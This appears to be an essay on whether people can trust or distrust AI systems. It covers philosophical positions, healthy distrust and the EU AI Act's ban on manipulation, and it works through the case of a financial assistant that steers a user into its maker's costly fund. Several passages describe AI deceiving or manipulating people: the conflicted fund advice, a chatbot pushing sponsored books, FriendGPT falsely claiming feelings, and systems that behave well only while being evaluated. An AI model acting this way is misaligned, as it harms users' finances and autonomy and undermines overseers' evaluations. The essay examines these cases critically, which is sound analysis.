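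### Testing the argument

There is strong evidence that agents can gain trust they do not deserve, if "trust" includes believing a machine and following its advice. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, won more approval without becoming much more accurate. The evidence is much weaker if trust means expecting goodwill, because few experiments have measured this expectation.

Calling trust misplaced requires some standard of trust, but not a complete one. People can agree that it is a mistake to trust an assistant that gets half of all drug interactions wrong, just as they can agree that a knife is blunt without agreeing how sharp a good knife should be. Some wrongs can be identified without any standard of trust. For example, a scammer who uses a chatbot to pose as a software engineer from Mumbai is lying, whatever the victim's attitude to the chatbot.

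Ryan says that all trust in AI is misplaced. But if trusting a machine were like giving the number seven a colour, that trust would be neither well placed nor misplaced. Giubilini takes this stricter view in a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, where he says that we can neither trust nor distrust tools, for the same reason. On either view, people still need to use reliability to tell good assistants from bad ones.

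Those who think people can trust machines disagree about when people should trust them. Taddeo looks at an agent's success rate, while Zanotti and colleagues also consider the values in its design. An accurate assistant that sells its users' data could meet Taddeo's standard but not theirs.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that rules should follow the standard for trust rather than, say, the harm a system does. People with different standards may also support the same rules. Neither Ryan nor Taddeo, for example, would object to a company publishing its assistant's error rate.

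### A financial assistant recommends its maker's fund

Suppose Daniel has used an AI financial assistant for a year. It told him to pay off his credit card before investing, and it found him a better savings account. Now he has €50,000 to invest, and the assistant recommends a fund run by the assistant's maker. This fund charges 1.8% a year, while an almost identical one elsewhere charges 0.2%. If both grow by 5% a year before charges, the recommended fund will leave him with about €11,400 less after ten years. He doesn't compare the two funds, because the assistant has always been right.

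| Position | What the wrong is | Who answers for it | Remedy | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in machines is a category mistake | The company encouraged Daniel to see a tool as an adviser who was on his side | The company | Stop designs that invite trust; publish how reliable the advice is | Why the thirteenth month was worse than the first twelve |
| People can trust machines, rightly or wrongly | Daniel's trust was misplaced on this subject, because the assistant's advice about its maker's funds was poor | The company's managers, for Buechner and Tavani; other accounts leave this open | Test advice about the maker's products separately; prompt customers to check it | Why Daniel can complain of more than a faulty tool |
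| Trust belongs to the organisation | The company used its position as his adviser to sell him a poor fund | The company | Legal duty to put clients first; compensation | How Daniel could have noticed, and what went wrong if nobody at the company wanted this advice |

Who is responsible for the wrong hardly depends on the concept of trust. The company could not blame its software under any of the positions, and the accounts that leave responsibility open are compatible with holding the company responsible.

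The positions disagree more about when the wrong began. For Ryan, it began when the company first presented the assistant as someone to trust, and the expensive fund only made the mistake costly. For Taddeo or Ferrario, Daniel's trust could have been well placed for a year, and the trouble began when he extended it to a subject the assistant handled poorly. For Schneier, it depends on when the company put its own interests first. If the company had planned from the start to win customers over with good advice and then sell them the fund, it was already wronging Daniel when it found him the savings account.

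The reliability figures that Dorsch and Deroy recommend might not have helped Daniel, because a score based on the assistant's first twelve months would have been excellent.

The positions differ more if the maker's fund happens to be the best one available. Daniel then loses nothing, so Taddeo's account gives little reason to object. Ryan would object to the invitation to trust just as much as before. Someone who wants AI companies to have the duties of a lawyer or doctor might also object, because a lawyer who secretly takes a commission does wrong even if her client gets a good deal.

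### Whether people could still distrust machines

After Daniel finds out about the charges, he might say that he distrusts the assistant. The philosopher Juri Viehoff argued in 2023 that a concept of trust confined to agents would rule out this response. Viehoff uses "agents" to mean beings with advanced capacities such as motives and responsibility, so a chat assistant doesn't count.

Viehoff treats the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept it would be best to have instead of which one people have now. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto because it fitted the best theories of how planets form. Viehoff thinks a concept of trust should do four things:

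- distinguish trust from reliance;
- explain why people act as they do and how they cooperate;
- account for how people feel when trust fails;
- make sense of distrust as well as trust.

He compares the agent-only concept with a broader one, such as Nguyen's, and concludes that neither is clearly better. The agent-only concept highlights that trusting people can motivate them. A babysitter may take more care because the parents are counting on her, but trusting a rope does not make it hold better. The broader concept helps people decide what they can safely stop checking. But it oddly implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had simply stopped wondering whether he would appear.

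Viehoff is less convincing about feelings. The agent-only concept seems to have the advantage here, since a machine can't betray anyone. He replies that many failures of trust between people aren't betrayals either. When a student he trusted to attend an online meeting doesn't turn up, he is only slightly annoyed. He suggests that such cases share the sudden reversal of an expectation, which a violinist might also experience if her bow failed during a concert. But this account is too weak, because a sudden storm can reverse a walker's expectation of a dry day without any failure of trust.

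The comparison so far assumes that everyone uses the same concept and knows which one it is. But people who apply the word "trust" to machines may still infer that the machines mean well, as Ryan worries. Viehoff borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Her children's school would probably have defined a parent as a biological parent, but in practice it treated whoever mainly looked after a child as the parent. The school could remove the mismatch by excluding other carers or by changing its definition. Similarly, we could stop calling machines trustworthy, or teach people that the word implies no goodwill when applied to a machine.

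Critics could answer that people will go on inferring goodwill whatever they are taught. Viehoff accepts that they might, but he thinks the broader concept may be worth the risk. If it makes no sense to trust a machine, it makes no sense to distrust it either, and people can only decline to rely on it. He thinks people need more than this when a technology is hard to understand and comes from large companies whose aims may differ from those of its users, especially if people more or less have to use it.

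He adds that people sometimes trust someone to make that person more trustworthy, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Openly trusting or distrusting a system might likewise push its designers to meet a higher standard. The designers could escape this pressure if people accepted that all talk of trusting machines is a mistake.

Giubilini's position shows that someone can knowingly accept the loss of distrust. He uses Holton's example of a climber who can either grab a rope or take a companion's hand. She could calculate whether the rope will hold her, but not whether her companion will make the effort, so only taking the hand involves trust. Daniel's assistant fits neither case, because it makes no effort for anyone, yet he couldn't have predicted its advice about the fund from a year of good advice about other things.

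Daniel has learned that the assistant's errors favour its maker, which "unreliable" doesn't quite describe. But he can call the assistant biased, and on Ryan's account he could also distrust the company. People therefore lose less under the agent-only concept than Viehoff suggests. They would lose most when they don't know whom a system serves, because they then have no organisation to distrust.

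Viehoff admits that the balance of benefits and risks is partly an empirical question. Researchers could test it by telling half of a group that people can only rely on AI, never trust or distrust it, and then seeing which half is slower to suspect a biased assistant.

Encouraging anger at machines may also divert blame from the companies behind them. Viehoff has some sympathy for a compromise proposed by the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which people can expect a system to do its job properly but should blame its designers if it doesn't. Daniel could then distrust the assistant's advice about funds and still direct his complaint to the company.

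### Distrusting a system that works

Daniel had reason to be wary of the assistant even before it mentioned the fund, because its maker sold funds. Paaßen and colleagues call such justified wariness "healthy distrust". In their example, a health insurer sets premiums using an AI system that estimates people's risk of future illness. A customer may be right to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk. They think her distrust may be justified even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone.

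She distrusts the way the insurer uses the system, and might welcome the same estimate from her own doctor. Ryan could therefore accept healthy distrust as distrust of the insurer, which gives him a partial answer to Viehoff.

Paaßen and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished the risks people take through their own decisions from the dangers they face because of others' decisions. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the system, whereas the customer only faces a danger. Luhmann connected trust with taking risks, so on his view it makes no sense to expect the customer to trust the system.

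Healthy distrust can be hard to tell from prejudice, particularly because Paaßen and colleagues allow such distrust to begin with a feeling that something isn't right. They propose examining what the distrust relies on, since nobody can doubt everything at once. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with her experience of the disease has a better basis than a patient who just dislikes computers.

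Paaßen and colleagues concede that many people lack the knowledge for healthy distrust or can't act on it, for instance because they need a welfare payment from an office that uses the system. They also cite psychological research in which distrust helped people in unusual situations where routine strategies worked badly, but could make them reject correct information. Healthy distrust may also delay useful systems, but they think the delay is worth it for many current uses of AI, given past discrimination and surveillance.

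*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") argues for epistemic vigilance, a less demanding approach. On this view, people can trust AI in Nguyen's sense, but they should be ready to suspend their trust when they notice signs that a system is unreliable. They don't have to look for such signs, because actively searching would be incompatible with trust. A sleeping parent who wakes when the baby cries is vigilant in this way.

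Vigilance helps against failures that people can see. But the assistant would probably recommend the poor fund in the same tone as the good savings account, and most of the people whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered towards sponsored books noticed no bias. Healthy distrust would have served Daniel better because it starts with the question of who profits. If he had doubted everything the assistant told him, though, he would have missed a year of good advice. He would have done best to be vigilant in general and distrustful whenever the company had something to sell.

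### Protecting people without settling the concept

A sceptic could reply that none of this is necessary, because regulators can measure how much people rely on a system and what harm they suffer, and leave the meaning of "trust" to philosophers. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a good test of this reply, because it bans some forms of manipulation without mentioning trust in its definition of them.

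The main ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions all hold. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quotes and interprets them, and the table applies them to Daniel's case.

| Condition | Daniel's case |
| --- | --- |
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met if it misled him into thinking the fund was his best choice; probably not if it openly advertised its maker's fund |
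| These aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Probably met if he would otherwise have chosen the cheaper fund |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Uncertain |

The ban doesn't require anyone to have intended the distortion. Lawmakers widened the original proposal so that it could cover unintended effects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they succeed in training on human feedback. The guidelines also treat it as deceptive for a system to learn to recognise an evaluation and behave well only until the evaluation ends. Lawmakers have therefore largely avoided deciding, for this ban, whether manipulation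 requires a manipulator.

They haven't avoided it completely, because the Act still says "purposefully manipulative", and the guidelines exclude incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The Commission also wouldn't normally treat a chatbot's accidental false statements as deceptive if the provider warns users and builds in safeguards. This exclusion doesn't extend to sensitive areas such as health, so it may not cover a pharmacy's assistant. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

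Significant harm is the hardest condition to judge in Daniel's case. The guidelines count financial loss as harm and list factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A loss of €11,400 might be enough. If the fund charged 0.5% instead of 1.8%, Daniel would lose about €2,300 over the ten years, but 100,000 customers like him would together lose well over €200 million. Even then, Article 5 might not apply, because the Commission thinks the effect on each individual must also be significant.

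The regulator would also have to decide whether the assistant had impaired Daniel's ability to make an informed decision. Daniel didn't compare the funds because the assistant had given him good advice for a year, and giving good advice isn't a manipulative technique. The assistant could still have manipulated him by using the confidence it had earned to pass off a sales pitch as advice. The regulator could decide this by asking what an ordinary customer would have understood and whether it was reasonable to rely on the assistant, without needing to know whether Daniel expected goodwill.

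If the regulator found a breach, it could fine the company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Whether Daniel got his money back would depend on liability law. He might also have a case under EU consumer law, which covers misleading practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision, even if they cause no significant harm. This supports the sceptic, because in cases like Daniel's, regulators can test systems, punish companies and compensate customers without an agreed account of trust.

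### Questions that measuring harm leaves open

The sceptic's approach is less useful when nobody suffers a measurable harm. Suppose Alan talks to FriendGPT for years, believes its claim that his troubles hurt it, and is happier as a result. Article 5 would not apply. Anyone who thinks trust requires goodwill would still call his trust misplaced, but Nguyen might not. A government deciding whether to ban machines from claiming to have feelings can't avoid this disagreement by measuring Alan's happiness.

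Daniel's case raises a similar question if the maker's fund is the best available. He has suffered no measurable loss, and an inspector who compared the assistant's advice with the market would approve it. Daniel may still feel wronged if he learns that the assistant would have recommended the fund even if a better one had been available. Whether he is right depends on whether the company owed him loyalty as well as good results. This is a question about what people may expect from an organisation that offers to advise them, whether the adviser is a human or a machine.

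If the insurer's system estimates the customer's risk accurately, she can't point to a loss either. She then has no good reason to object if reliability is all that matters, though she may have one if Paaßen and colleagues are right, and the insurer might then owe her an assessment by a person. But she could demand this because she distrusts the insurer, without believing that anyone can trust or distrust a machine.
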